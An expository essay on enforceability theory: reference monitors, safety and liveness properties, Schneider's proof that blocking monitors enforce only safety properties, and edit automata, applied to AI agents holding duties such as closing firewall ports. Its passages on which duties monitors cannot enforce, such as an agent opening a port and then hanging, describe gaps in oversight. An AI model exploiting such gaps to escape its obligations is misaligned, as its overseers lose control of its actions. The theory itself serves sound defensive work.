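# Why blocking monitors cannot enforce obligations: safety, liveness, deadlines and AI agents

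## Background: safety, liveness and reference monitors (1972 to 1987)

In computer security, an obligation is an action, such as deleting a file or paying a fee, that a person or program must take after being granted access to something. Runtime enforcement is the study of how one component can watch a running program and hold it to a set of rules. Enforceability theory, the mathematical part of that field, studies which rules each kind of component can enforce. Its basic concepts come from work on operating systems and parallel programs in the 1970s and 1980s. They apply equally well to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out by calling software tools.

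An agent that looks after a company's servers might have two duties. If it tests a connection by opening a port in the firewall (the filter that decides which network traffic gets through), it must close the port again. If it finds a fault, it must report it to a person. In both cases, an action or event, called the trigger, brings the duty into force, and the duty is then pending until a later action discharges it.

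Closing a port and reporting a fault differ in who could do the work. Closing a port takes one command, which any program with the port number and the right permissions could issue in the agent's place. Reporting a fault takes judgement about whether a strange line in a log is a fault, what the person needs to know about it, and which person to tell. A simple program could send a blank message on the agent's behalf, but that wouldn't count as a report.

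### The reference monitor

The standard model of a component that monitors programs dates from 1972. The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's plan for making this possible. The panel worried most about malicious users who have legitimate accounts and write programs to reach data above their clearance. Guards and locked rooms don't stop such users, so the panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a running program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be written as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might access, and entries such as "read" or "write".

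The idea probably came from several people. Schell, Downey and Popek, of the Air Force's computer security branch, wrote that their internal working notes of 1972 had influenced several efforts, including the Anderson study. Schell also managed that study for the Air Force.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, set three requirements for the mechanism that implements the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, and it must run on every reference, including the operating system's own. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, which amounts to being capable of proof. The panel's example of failure was a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting on a user's request,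 which broke the second requirement. Counting the whole operating system as part of the monitor would meet that requirement but break the third, because the monitor would then have 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

Here, a reference monitor is any component that observes every security-relevant action before it takes effect. A blocking monitor is a reference monitor that can only allow the action, refuse it or halt the run. The distinction matters because "reference monitor" has come to be used more loosely since 1972. *On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, 2005) applies the term to programs that can also trigger corrective actions, such as penalties.

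### Traces and properties

To reason about rules exactly, we can represent a run of a program as a trace, the finite or infinite sequence of actions and clock ticks that the run produces. A short run of the server agent might produce the trace *open, test, tick, close*. A prefix is the part of a trace seen so far, so *open, test* is a prefix of that trace and of many others.

A property is the set of traces that comply with some rule. A program has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. Many rules define properties, but some don't, because whether a trace belongs to the set must depend on that trace alone. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which later connected these definitions to the theory of monitors, gives information flow as a rule that fails this test. Whether a run leaks the value of *x* through *y* depends partly on what values *y* would have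 taken in other possible runs, which a single trace doesn't show. The port rule and the fault rule pass the test. Given a complete trace, for example, one can check whether a close follows each open.

A bad prefix is one that no continuation can bring back into compliance. For example, if a rule forbids the agent to touch the payroll database, any prefix in which the agent has read from that database is a bad prefix.

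### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one might want to prove of a program into two types. A safety property is a statement that something will not happen, and a liveness property is a statement that something must happen. He was generalising from two properties that people proved of sequential programs, partial correctness (the program never stops with a wrong answer) and termination (it does stop). Lamport later recalled that he needed broader notions because few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to terminate. He took the names from Petri nets, an older formalism in which, according to his later note on the paper, the terms have very different formal meanings.

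In Lamport's simplest example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer, and the liveness property is that the two processes never stop sending and receiving. For the safety proof, Lamport could allow executions in which one process never gets a turn, because a frozen process can't overfill the buffer. For the liveness proof, he had to exclude them and consider only executions in which every process that has not halted keeps taking steps forever. An agent that opens a port and then hangs is frozen in this sense. Hanging breaks no prohibition, but it leaves the port open.

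Lamport's descriptions were informal. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the definition of liveness that the field has used since, next to a definition of safety adapted from Lamport's own later work. Write σ for a trace, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and αβ for the finite sequence α followed by the continuation β. Then P is a safety property if

∀σ: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σ[..i]β ∉ P

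In words: whenever a trace violates P, some finite prefix of it already violates P for good, whatever comes afterwards. Every violation shows up as a bad prefix. And P is a liveness property if

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

In words: every finite prefix has at least one continuation that complies. A liveness property has no bad prefixes at all.

Alpern and Schneider worked with infinite sequences of program states, and treated a run that ends as one that repeats its last state forever. Schneider later defined safety for both finite and infinite executions, which is more convenient for agents because most of their runs end. Both definitions give the same results for the examples here.

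The "∃β" in the second formula ranges over all sequences of actions that one could write down, so a prefix counts as continuable even if this particular agent would never produce the continuation.

### The port rule in symbols

Temporal logic, which is used for statements about how things change over time, can express such rules compactly. Pnueli (1977) reduced program correctness to two main concepts, invariance (something holds throughout the run) and eventuality, and the logic has an operator for each. G φ, read "always φ", is true at a point in a trace if φ holds at that point and at every later one. F φ, read "eventually φ", is true if φ holds at that point or at some later one. Lecture notes from MIT (2015) express safety as G ¬bad and liveness as F good.

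The port rule combines the two operators:

G(open → F close)

Whenever the agent opens the port, it closes the port at some later point in the trace. If there are several ports, each needs its own copy of the rule, because otherwise closing one port would satisfy the rule for all of them. Lamport already had a relation of this kind, usually read "leads to", between a condition and another that must later come true.

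The formula is a liveness property, although the G at the start may suggest safety. After any prefix, even one in which the agent has opened the port and left it open for a month, the agent can *close* the port and never open it again. Every open in the resulting trace has a close after it, so the trace complies. The rule therefore has no bad prefix.

The rule is not a safety property either. The infinite trace *open, tick, tick, tick, ...* violates it, but there is no tick at which an observer can say that the violation has become final. A run that ends with the port open also violates the rule, but its actions could have been the start of a longer run that complied.

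The fault rule is G(fault → F report), and the same argument applies with *report* in place of *close*. The formulas don't show how the two duties differ, because the logic treats *report* as one more symbol that can appear in a trace. Whether a machine could sensibly produce a report depends on facts outside the logic.

Alpern and Schneider considered narrower definitions of liveness. One of them, "absolute liveness", would exclude the port rule because it requires that attaching any compliant trace to any prefix produce another compliant trace. A trace in which nobody touches the port complies, but attaching it to the prefix *open* leaves the port open forever. Alpern and Schneider rejected this definition because it would also exclude rules of the form "every request eventually gets service", which were standard examples of liveness.

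They also argued against widening the definition. A wider definition would count some property P as liveness even though some prefix α has no continuation that satisfies P. But then α is itself a bad thing that P forbids, so P is at least partly a safety property. They did not claim to have proved the definition correct, since "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined concepts. Dederichs and Weber later complained that arbitrary liveness properties are problematic. *Comments on Safety and Liveness from a Methodological Point of View* agreed, but attributed the problem to the nature of liveness, not to its definition.

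### Every property splits in two

Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose the company tightens the port rule so that the agent must close each port it opens and may not open another until it has. The prefix *open, open* is bad, so the rule isn't a liveness property. The infinite trace *open, tick, tick, ...* violates the rule but has no bad prefix, so the rule isn't a safety property either.

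Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the safety part is the set of all traces with no bad prefix for P, and the liveness part is P together with every trace that has a bad prefix. The intersection is exactly P, because a trace in both parts has no bad prefix and so can be in the liveness part only by being in P.

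The liveness part is a liveness property if every prefix α has a continuation in it. If α is not bad, some continuation is in P and therefore in the liveness part. If α is bad, every continuation has a bad prefix and so belongs to the liveness part.

For the tightened rule, the safety part is "never two opens without a close between them". The liveness part can be G(open → F close), since the two together give back the rule. The construction yields a slightly weaker liveness part, which also admits every trace containing a double open, even if the last port stays open. The split is therefore not unique, and in practice people choose the liveness part that reads most naturally. Alpern and Schneider's proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense ones. Two years later, in *Recognizing safety and liveness* (1987), they extended the decomposition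 to Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite sequences.

Requiring two safety properties together always gives a safety property, but requiring two liveness properties together may not give a liveness property, which matters to anyone writing several rules at once. For example, "eventually the port stays open for good" and "eventually the port stays closed for good" are both liveness properties, because any prefix can be extended to satisfy either one, but no trace satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider acknowledged in a footnote that the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness for this reason.

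### Provisions and obligations

Safety and liveness classify rules by how they can be violated. Access control divides rules by time instead. Hilty and colleagues use "provision" for a condition on the past or present that must hold before a reference monitor grants access, and "obligation" for a condition on what happens afterward. In their examples, a provision requires the owner's explicit consent when someone requests personal data, and an obligation requires the recipient to delete the data within a month.

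The server agent can have both a provision and an obligation attached to the same action. "The agent may open a port only if an engineer has approved the request" is a provision, because the approval either exists or doesn't when the agent tries to open the port. "The agent must close the port afterwards" is an obligation, because the trace at that moment cannot show whether the agent will comply. This division by time does not match the division into safety and liveness. "Do not pass the data on" is also an obligation, but it is a safety property, which the recipient can honour by doing nothing.

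## A monitor that can only stop a program (2000)

Whether a blocking monitor can enforce a rule depends on whether the rule is a safety property, not on whether it concerns the time before or after access. Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor that works by watching a program and stopping it cannot enforce a rule exactly unless that rule is a safety property. Rushby had reached a similar conclusion about operating-system kernels in 1989, but his arguments were informal and depended on the operations that a kernel provides. Schneider's proof depends only on what the monitor can observe and do, so it covers monitors that check single memory accesses as well as those that check an agent's calls to a firewall tool.

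### The class EM

Schneider called his class of mechanisms EM, for execution monitoring. An EM monitor checks each step a program, called the target, is about to take, and terminates the target if the step would violate the rule. Firewalls, security kernels and most of the protection built into operating systems and hardware belong to this class.

An EM monitor has access only to the steps the target has taken so far and the step it is attempting. It has no information about what the target will do next or would have done with different input. EM excludes compilers that analyse the program's text, because they can draw conclusions about runs that haven't happened. It also excludes tools that edit the program before running it.

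Schneider also considered a milder response than termination, in which the monitor notifies the target that a step is unacceptable and the target tries another. Adding this option to EM does not change which rules can be enforced, so a blocking monitor, which can refuse a step as well as halt the run, is subject to the same limit as one that only halts. Requiring the monitor always to respond this way would shrink the set of enforceable rules, because under some safety properties the target can reach a point where no next step is acceptable, and the monitor then has to end the run. Basin, Jugé and colleagues describe a similar arrangement as a query in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012). The target requests permission for each action and, if denied, continues with a different one.

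### Why such a monitor enforces only safety properties

Schneider derives three conditions from how an EM monitor works. Let P be the set of traces the monitor accepts, where a finite trace counts as a possible complete run.

The monitor observes one run at a time, so it can enforce only properties, which are rules that each trace satisfies or violates on its own. This already excludes rules about information flow.

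The monitor also can't look ahead. Suppose that a finite trace α would violate the rule if the run stopped there, but that some longer trace αβ would comply. The monitor can't let α through in the hope that β will follow, because the target may stop after α. It has to reject α, and with it every continuation:

∀α: α ∉ P ⇒ ∀β: αβ ∉ P

Finally, a monitor that rejects a run has to do so at some particular moment, after finitely many steps:

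∀σ: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i: σ[..i] ∉ P

If a trace σ is outside P, then some prefix of σ is also outside P, by the finite-rejection condition. Every continuation of that prefix is outside P too, by the no-look-ahead condition. So every trace that violates P has a prefix with no continuation in P, which is the definition of a safety property.

Removing runs from a program can never break a safety property, so EM monitors are easy to combine. Several monitors watching the same target together enforce all of their rules. For the same reason, a monitor that enforces a strict rule also keeps the target within any looser rule that the strict one implies. Schneider warned that this can have a serious drawback, since the strict rule may forbid harmless runs. In the extreme case, a rule that forbids everything implies every other rule.

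### A security automaton for the port

Schneider specified enforceable rules with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more initial states, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and each step of the target. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the target. If the automaton has a transition for the step the target attempts, the monitor allows the step and updates the state. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the target. One of his examples is a two-state automaton that stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file.

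Two states are also enough for the safety part of the tightened port rule, "never two opens without a close between them". The automaton starts in the state "port closed".

| Current state | Agent attempts *open* | Agent attempts *close* | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port closed | Allow, go to "port open" | Allow, stay | Allow, stay |
| Port open | No transition: halt the agent | Allow, go to "port closed" | Allow, stay |

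If an agent attempts *open, test, open*, the monitor allows the first *open* and the *test*, then halts the agent before the second *open* takes effect. If an agent produces *open, tick, tick, ...*, the monitor has a transition for every step, so it lets the agent leave the port open forever.

We could make the automaton stricter by removing transitions, so that an agent with an open port may do nothing except test the connection or close the port. Schneider gives an example of this form from electronic commerce, in which a seller who has been paid may take no action except to provide the service. The seller can still take the money and stop. A guarantee of service after payment would not be a safety property, so no security automaton can specify it. Similarly, the stricter port automaton makes an agent with more work to do close the port first, but it has no effect on an agent that hangs.

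An automaton like this works only if the monitor can stop the target from producing further steps and the target cannot change the automaton's state. The monitor's memory is also finite, but some safety properties need ever more of it. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. He didn't expect this to matter in practice, because real security policies need little storage.

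A more practical difficulty is defining the automaton's symbols to cover every action they are meant to represent. Schneider pointed out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. An agent might open a port with the firewall tool, by editing a configuration file, or by running a script that does either. If *open* covers only the firewall tool, the automaton enforces a weaker rule than intended.

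### Refusing the trigger or losing control of the duty

The original port rule, G(open → F close), has no bad prefixes, so a monitor never detects a violation that it could stop. If the monitor halts the agent while the port is open, the port stays open for good. Refusing the agent's other actions doesn't help either, because the rule requires a *close* and a blocking monitor cannot supply one.

The monitor therefore has to allow or refuse *open* when an agent attempts it. If it allows the action, it can no longer ensure that the agent closes the port. If it refuses, the duty to close the port never arises, so the trace complies. But it then has to refuse every agent, including those that would have closed the port a second later, because their traces up to that point can be identical to those of agents that would have left it open.

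Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, defined the two requirements that conflict here. They treat a monitor as something that transforms the sequence of actions σ that the target attempts into the sequence τ that actually takes effect. Soundness requires that τ always comply with the rule. Transparency requires that the monitor preserve every σ that already complies. In its strict form, where preserving a sequence means leaving it exactly as it is, the two requirements are

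τ ∈ P, and σ ∈ P ⇒ τ = σ

A monitor that refuses every *open* is sound for the port rule but not transparent. No sound blocking monitor can be more permissive without relying on knowledge of the particular agent, because the agent may hang immediately after an *open* is allowed, and the trace then violates the rule. The monitor actually enforces "never open the port", a safety property that implies the port rule. Schneider noted that EM mechanisms presented as protection against information leaks also enforce a stricter rule than the one people want.

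Whether this is acceptable depends on the agent's job, since an agent that tests connections needs to open ports and one that only rotates log files doesn't.

Stating transparency explicitly also gives a shorter proof of the limit, which Ligatti and colleagues used. Suppose a halting monitor is both sound and transparent, and some trace σ violates the rule without having a bad prefix. Then every prefix of σ begins some compliant trace, which the monitor must let through unchanged. So the monitor lets through every prefix of σ, and therefore σ itself, which means it isn't sound. For the port rule, σ is *open, tick, tick, ...*.

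The proof fails without transparency. Earlier work by the same group also studied "conservative enforcement", which requires only soundness, and a monitor that refuses every *open* does enforce the port rule in that sense. Ligatti and colleagues set this definition aside because it doesn't match what people intuitively expect of a monitor. The claim that a blocking monitor can't enforce an obligation therefore needs a qualification. Such a monitor can prevent violations of the port rule by refusing every *open*, so that no one incurs the duty to close, but it can't permit the opening and also guarantee the closing.

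For the fault rule, the monitor may not have this choice, because it can't prevent a disk from failing. In one of their examples, Basin and colleagues likewise assume that the monitor can observe a failure but can't prevent it. The monitor could satisfy the rule by stopping the agent from reading the logs, so that the agent never finds a fault to report, but that would defeat the rule's purpose.

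### Finite and infinite runs

The port rule fails Schneider's conditions under either way of modelling a run. If finite traces count as complete runs, *open* alone violates the rule, while *open, close* complies. A monitor that rejected *open* would also have to reject *open, close*, so the rule breaks the no-look-ahead condition.

If only infinite traces count as complete runs, *open* alone is incomplete, and a monitor can accept it without accepting a violation. The same is true of *open, tick* and every longer prefix of *open, tick, tick, ...* But the infinite trace itself violates the rule, and the monitor has accepted all of its prefixes, so this time the rule breaks the finite-rejection condition.

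In the infinite model, the trace of a halted program must also be defined. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) has a finished program repeat a special end event forever. If a monitor halts the agent after *open*, the trace is therefore *open, end, end, ...*, which never contains *close*. Halting the agent makes the violation permanent in this model, as it does in the finite one.

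Some rules are safety properties only if the model excludes finite traces. Basin and colleagues give the example of the set of all infinite traces that begin with a particular action *a*. If only infinite traces exist, this is a safety property, because no later action can correct a wrong first one. If finite traces exist as well, it is not, because the empty trace lies outside the set but some of its continuations lie inside. A monitor that halts a program attempting a wrong first action leaves the empty trace, which is also outside the set, so halting doesn't enforce the rule.

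### Safety properties that a monitor still cannot enforce

The theorem shows that every rule an EM monitor enforces exactly is a safety property, but Schneider already knew that some safety properties have no EM monitor.

A monitor must also be able to compute its verdict. Hamlen and colleagues add this condition to the three earlier ones and credit it to Viswanathan: an algorithm must be able to decide, for any finite prefix, whether the prefix is acceptable. In their model, the first event of every trace encodes the program's text, so a monitor can consult it. Suppose a test accepts a trace exactly when the program that produced it halts on every input. The test gives the same verdict on every prefix of a run, so it meets all three earlier conditions, even though "the program eventually halts" is a liveness property. Only the computability condition excludes the test, because no algorithm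 can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The test "this program always closes the ports it opens" fails for the same reason.

Under all four conditions, the class equals the co-recursively enumerable properties of programs. For each of these properties, an algorithm can detect any violating program in finite time, but it may run forever on a program that complies.

Hamlen and colleagues showed that even this class is too large, because a rule can meet all four conditions and still forbid the monitor's own intervention. A monitor that can only terminate programs can't enforce "never terminate", although every violation becomes visible when the end event occurs. It also can't enforce "perform a certain action before terminating". The rule "close the port before the run ends" is of this second type. It is a safety property, and *open, end* is a bad prefix, but a monitor that terminates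 the agent while the port is open produces that prefix.

In another of their examples, a monitor detects a violation too late. A service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program announces that it has released the resource, the service may lend it to another program, so the first program must never use it again. A monitor can detect a use that comes after a release, but by then the service may have lent the resource to another program, so that two programs are using it at once. Hamlen and colleagues concluded that a rule is enforceable only if the program and the monitor together produce compliant runs.

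Ligatti and colleagues found just one computable safety property that no sound monitor can enforce, the property that every trace violates. Even doing nothing violates it, so the monitor has no compliant output to produce. Their theorem states that truncation automata, which accept each action or halt the target, enforce exactly the computable safety properties that the empty trace satisfies. This leaves out only that one property, because the empty trace is a prefix of every other trace, so a safety property that excludes it excludes every trace.

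These results use different models, so they don't conflict, even though "never terminate" is missing from the second list of exceptions. For Ligatti and colleagues, finite traces are complete runs, and halting a program adds no event to its trace. "Never terminate" is then a liveness property, because any finite trace has an infinite continuation, so it is not a counterexample to a theorem about safety properties. Their model also lets the monitor stop the trace at any point, which is not always realistic.

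Schneider uses availability to show what happens when a monitor lacks that power. "No user is denied a resource forever" is not a safety property, because a user who has waited for a year might still get the resource at the next step. Gligor had proposed a version in which no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds. This version is a safety property, since any prefix that contains too long a wait already violates it. But an EM monitor can't enforce it, because halting the program doesn't stop time from passing.

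An EM monitor can enforce the maximum waiting time if it is measured in the program's execution steps instead of seconds. The monitor halts the program before it reaches the limit, and a halted program takes no further steps. This satisfies the rule as written, but the user the rule was meant to protect still doesn't have the resource.

Basin and colleagues later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for enforceability that allow for events a monitor can't prevent. If the monitor can prevent every action, as in Schneider's basic setting, a rule is enforceable exactly when it is a safety property, the empty trace complies with it, and an algorithm can decide whether any given finite trace is the start of a compliant one.

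### Which assumption each response gives up

There are still several ways to deal with obligations, each of which drops a different assumption of the theorem. The most direct is to let the monitor do more than block. The proof of 2000 covers only monitors that stop the target, although many people in computer security believed that no monitor could enforce more than safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues lifted this restriction with edit automata, which can also suppress actions and insert new ones, and so could insert the missing *close*.

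Static analysis examines a program's text before the run starts, so it is not limited to the steps already taken. It must reach a verdict in finite time, so it can only approximate answers to undecidable questions. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, an analysis replaces "the program eventually halts" with "the program halts within 100 steps". It therefore rejects slower programs that also halt, which is again a loss of transparency. For an AI agent, the text of the surrounding program may also reveal little, because the language model chooses the actions while the agent runs.

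Program rewriting drops the assumption that the mechanism leaves the target's code unchanged. A rewriter could add a *close* after each test in a maintenance script, provided that closing a port twice does no harm. Rewriting can enforce more than a monitor because it can change what the program does instead of only stopping it. Schneider and Erlingsson had built prototypes that inserted a security automaton into Intel machine code and Java programs, but the inserted code only halted the program when the automaton rejected a step, so the prototypes could enforce no more than a separate monitor.

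Adding a deadline changes the rule but doesn't give the monitor any new abilities. "Close the port within ten minutes" has bad prefixes, but the clock is again a problem because a monitor can observe clock ticks but can't prevent them.

A system can also detect violating traces instead of preventing them, and report them to someone who can respond. Basin and colleagues call this a simpler problem than enforcement, but G(open → F close) is still difficult because it has no bad prefix to detect.

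## Monitors that delay, suppress and insert actions (from 2001)

### The trigger and the duty in one transaction

A year after Schneider published his proof, *Enforcing Obligation with Security Monitors* (Ribeiro, Zúquete and Ferreira, 2001) described how a monitor that can only allow or refuse actions can still enforce some obligations. The method puts the trigger and the duty in one transaction, a group of actions that a database or similar system either completes or undoes as a whole. Actions inside the transaction take effect provisionally and become permanent only when the program commits it. The monitor refuses the commit if the program has performed the trigger without the duty.

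The method is part of SPL, a language for writing an organisation's access policies. In *SPL*, Ribeiro, Zúquete and colleagues began by asking how a monitor should respond when someone neglects an obligation. A monitor can enforce a prohibition by refusing the forbidden action when someone attempts it. An obligation without a deadline has no such moment, and no single response suits every case. SPL therefore allows only obligations that have a trigger. The system was in an acceptable state before the trigger, so returning to that state is a natural response if the obligation isn't fulfilled.

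Write T for the trigger and D for the duty. By ordinary logic,

(T ⇒ D) ⇔ (¬D ⇒ ¬T)

so "whoever opens the port must close it" amounts to "nobody may open the port who is not going to close it". This is a prohibition, but it depends on the future, and Schneider's argument rules it out because the program may stop between the trigger and the duty. Ribeiro and colleagues accept the argument and remove the gap. A program can't stop halfway through a transaction and leave half of its effects behind, because the system undoes whatever the program hasn't committed.

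Ribeiro and Ferreira later spelled out the translation, which they call aging, in *A policy-oriented language for expressing security specifications*. In their example, a student who registers with an online university must also register for at least one of its courses. Aging replaces the future event with a past one and moves the check to the end of the transaction, so the monitor refuses to commit a university registration unless a course registration has followed it. The new rule is a safety property whose bad prefixes end in a commit, so the theorem of 2000 still holds, but the platform now undoes any uncommitted registration.

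Many rules that sound like obligations don't need a transaction. For example, "anyone who runs the application must register as a user" can usually be rewritten as the provision "only registered users may run the application". Ribeiro and Ferreira found two situations in which this rewriting fails. In the first, two actions oblige each other, as when a course registration also requires a university registration, and whichever comes first leaves a duty pending. In the second, the duty depends on the trigger, for example because it needs a value that the trigger returns. The port rule and the fault rule both depend on their triggers, because closing a port before opening it achieves nothing and a fault can't be reported before it happens.

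At the time, most access control systems that supported obligations used an engine to carry out the duties itself. Ribeiro and Ferreira objected that such an engine is accountable to nobody and that an attacker who controls it can do everything. They conceded that an engine is more flexible and covers more cases. Their own method needs a transaction system, and it fails for actions that the system can't undo, such as printing a document. Transaction systems usually postpone such actions until everything else has finished, but some have to come earlier. A security monitor must also treat actions that change what people know, such as showing text on a screen, as impossible to undo, because reversing the transaction doesn't make the reader forget. Opening a port raises the same difficulty, because somebody may connect before the system closes it again.

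### Four kinds of automaton

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) examines what a monitor can achieve without a transaction system by editing the stream of actions that the target attempts. It compares four kinds of automaton, each of which can also accept an action unchanged.

| Automaton | What it can do besides accepting | A rule it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Halt the target | No access to a restricted file |
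| Suppression | Halt the target, drop single actions | Users must log in with authentication |
| Insertion | Halt the target, add actions | A passenger who boards must show a ticket |
| Edit | Halt the target, drop and add actions | Whoever takes apples must pay for them |

In the login example, an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone, so a suppression automaton can drop the unauthenticated login without changing the outcome for users who then authenticate. Users who don't authenticate are never logged in. A truncation automaton can't do this, because halting the session would also stop users who were about to authenticate.

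In the ticket example, a passenger on a San Francisco cable car may show her ticket before or after boarding. If she boards without having shown it, the insertion automaton adds the action of showing it to the driver. The monitor can perform this duty itself because it has the means to, because showing the ticket early counts, and because showing it twice has the same effect as showing it once. Closing a port twice is usually harmless too, but closing it early defeats the purpose of opening it. To guard against the agent stopping right after *open*, a monitor would have to add the *close* at once, and the agent would then test a closed port.

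The extra abilities matter only under some definitions of transparency. Ligatti and colleagues distinguish precise enforcement, in which the monitor passes on each action of a compliant trace before it reads the next one, from effective enforcement, in which the output only has to be equivalent to the compliant trace. The definition of equivalence depends on the system. It may ignore repeated actions or the order of independent actions, such as opening two different files, but two equivalent traces must either both satisfy the rule or both violate it.

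If the target can attempt any sequence of actions, all four automata precisely enforce the same rules, the safety properties. Suppose that *pay* alone violates a rule and *pay, confirm* complies. The monitor has to alter *pay*, because the agent may stop there. But precise enforcement requires the monitor to pass on *pay, confirm* action by action, so it can't alter *pay*. The ability to drop or add actions doesn't help, because the monitor has to use it before the agent either confirms or stops.

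Knowledge of the particular program can make up for the abilities a blocking monitor lacks, if something else restricts what the program can attempt. In one example, a tool has already added a command at every point where the program can exit, and the command closes all open resources. A truncation automaton can then allow the program to open a resource, even though the trace so far violates the rule, because every possible continuation repairs the violation.

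Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can effectively enforce every property, provided that an algorithm can check whether finite traces comply and that the empty trace complies. The automaton holds back all actions until the trace so far complies, then releases everything it has held. The proof covered only finite traces, which the group justified by noting that even web servers and operating systems stop eventually. But this meant they couldn't compare their result with the usual theory of safety and liveness, in which a rule such as "the program terminates" is about infinite traces.

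### Infinite renewal

In 2005, Ligatti and colleagues extended the theory to infinite traces and found that holding back actions no longer works for every rule. It works for a class that they call infinite renewal properties. A property P belongs to this class if, for every infinite trace σ,

σ ∈ P ⇔ σ[..i] ∈ P for infinitely many i

In a renewal property, an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. The definition puts no condition on finite traces, so every property is a renewal property if all runs end. An edit automaton can enforce any renewal property under the same two provisos as before, and its output for a compliant trace is then identical to the input, not just equivalent.

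Every safety property is a renewal property, because all prefixes of a compliant trace comply and a violating trace has only finitely many compliant prefixes. Some liveness properties are also renewal properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit". "The program terminates" is not one, because an infinite run violates it even though every prefix of that run is finite and so complies. "The program never terminates" is not one either, because none of its compliant traces has a compliant prefix.

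To see the construction at work, take an agent that orders spare parts. The rule is that a *confirm*, a message telling the supplier what the money is for, must eventually follow every *pay*:

G(pay → F confirm)

One *confirm* covers all payments before it. A finite trace complies if no payment is pending at its end. The formula has the same form as the port rule, so it is a liveness property and no blocking monitor can enforce it transparently.

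It is a renewal property, however, because an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. If a compliant infinite trace contains finitely many payments, a *confirm* follows the last one, and every prefix that includes this *confirm* complies. If it contains infinitely many payments, it also contains infinitely many confirmations, and each prefix that ends in a *confirm* complies. In an infinite trace that violates the rule, some *pay* has no *confirm* after it, so only the finitely many prefixes that end before this *pay* can comply.

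Suppose the agent attempts *browse, pay, browse, pay, confirm, pay, browse*. The edit automaton then behaves as follows.

| Agent attempts | Held after this step | Takes effect at this step |
|---|---|---|
| *browse* | nothing | *browse* |
| *pay* | *pay* | nothing |
| *browse* | *pay, browse* | nothing |
| *pay* | *pay, browse, pay* | nothing |
| *confirm* | nothing | *pay, browse, pay, confirm* |
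| *pay* | *pay* | nothing |
| *browse* | *pay, browse* | nothing |

At every step, the actions that have taken effect form the longest compliant prefix of what the agent has attempted. If the agent stops after the last *browse*, the third payment never goes through and the output complies. If the agent sends a *confirm* the next day, the monitor releases the payment then. An infinite compliant trace has infinitely many compliant prefixes, so every action eventually takes effect. When an infinite trace violates the policy, it has only finitely many compliant prefixes, and the output ends with the longest one.

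The automaton in this proof needs to insert actions only to put back those it has held, so it never inserts one that the agent hasn't attempted. In the formal model, when the automaton reads the *confirm*, it inserts *pay*, *browse*, *pay* and *confirm* one at a time, then drops the agent's own *confirm* from the input. If the agent neglects to confirm, the monitor cancels the payment rather than confirming it for the agent. It still lets through the payments of agents that do confirm, unlike a blocking monitor that refuses every *pay*.

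An edit automaton of this kind also cannot help when an agent opens a port and then hangs. It can insert an action only when it reads a new one from the target, so it does nothing more once the input ends. A monitor that acts when a clock ticks, without waiting for the agent, needs a different model.

Renewal properties are almost the only rules that an edit automaton can enforce with identical output. Ligatti and colleagues identified one further case, in which the trace so far has exactly one compliant continuation and the monitor can compute it. Suppose a rule lets a beacon stay off forever but requires it, once started, to signal at every step and do nothing else. The infinite trace *start, signal, signal, ...* complies, but its only compliant finite prefix is the empty one, so the rule is not a renewal property. When the automaton reads *start*, it can let the action through, then ignore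 the target and fulfil the obligation itself by inserting signals forever. Ligatti and colleagues thought that this case added little to the power of edit automata, since few rules leave only one way to comply.

### Overlapping duties

The pay and confirm rule is a renewal property partly because one confirmation settles all earlier payments. Suppose instead that each payment needs its own confirmation, and the agent attempts the endless sequence p₁ p₂ c₁ p₃ c₂ p₄ c₃ ..., where pₙ is the nth payment and cₙ is its confirmation. Ligatti and colleagues used this pattern, with resources that a program opens and closes, as an example of a liveness property outside the renewal class.

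| Latest action | Payments still pending |
|---|---|
| p₁ | 1 |
| p₂ | 1 and 2 |
| c₁ | 2 |
| p₃ | 2 and 3 |
| c₂ | 3 |
| p₄ | 3 and 4 |

The agent confirms the first payment two steps after making it and every later payment after three, so the infinite trace complies. But once the agent starts, some payment is always unconfirmed, so the only compliant prefix is the empty one. An edit automaton that waits for a compliant prefix therefore never lets any payment through. If it released p₁ early, the output would violate the rule whenever the agent stopped at that point. The payments would go through if the agent confirmed each one before making the next.

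Ligatti and colleagues showed that two resources are enough to produce the problem, using the sequence o₁ o₂ c₁ o₁ c₂ o₂ c₁ o₁ ..., where o and c stand for opening and closing. So the port rule is a renewal property if the agent uses one port but not if it uses two. The rule for each port separately is still a renewal property, so requiring two renewal properties together may not give another one, whereas requiring two safety properties together always gives a safety property.

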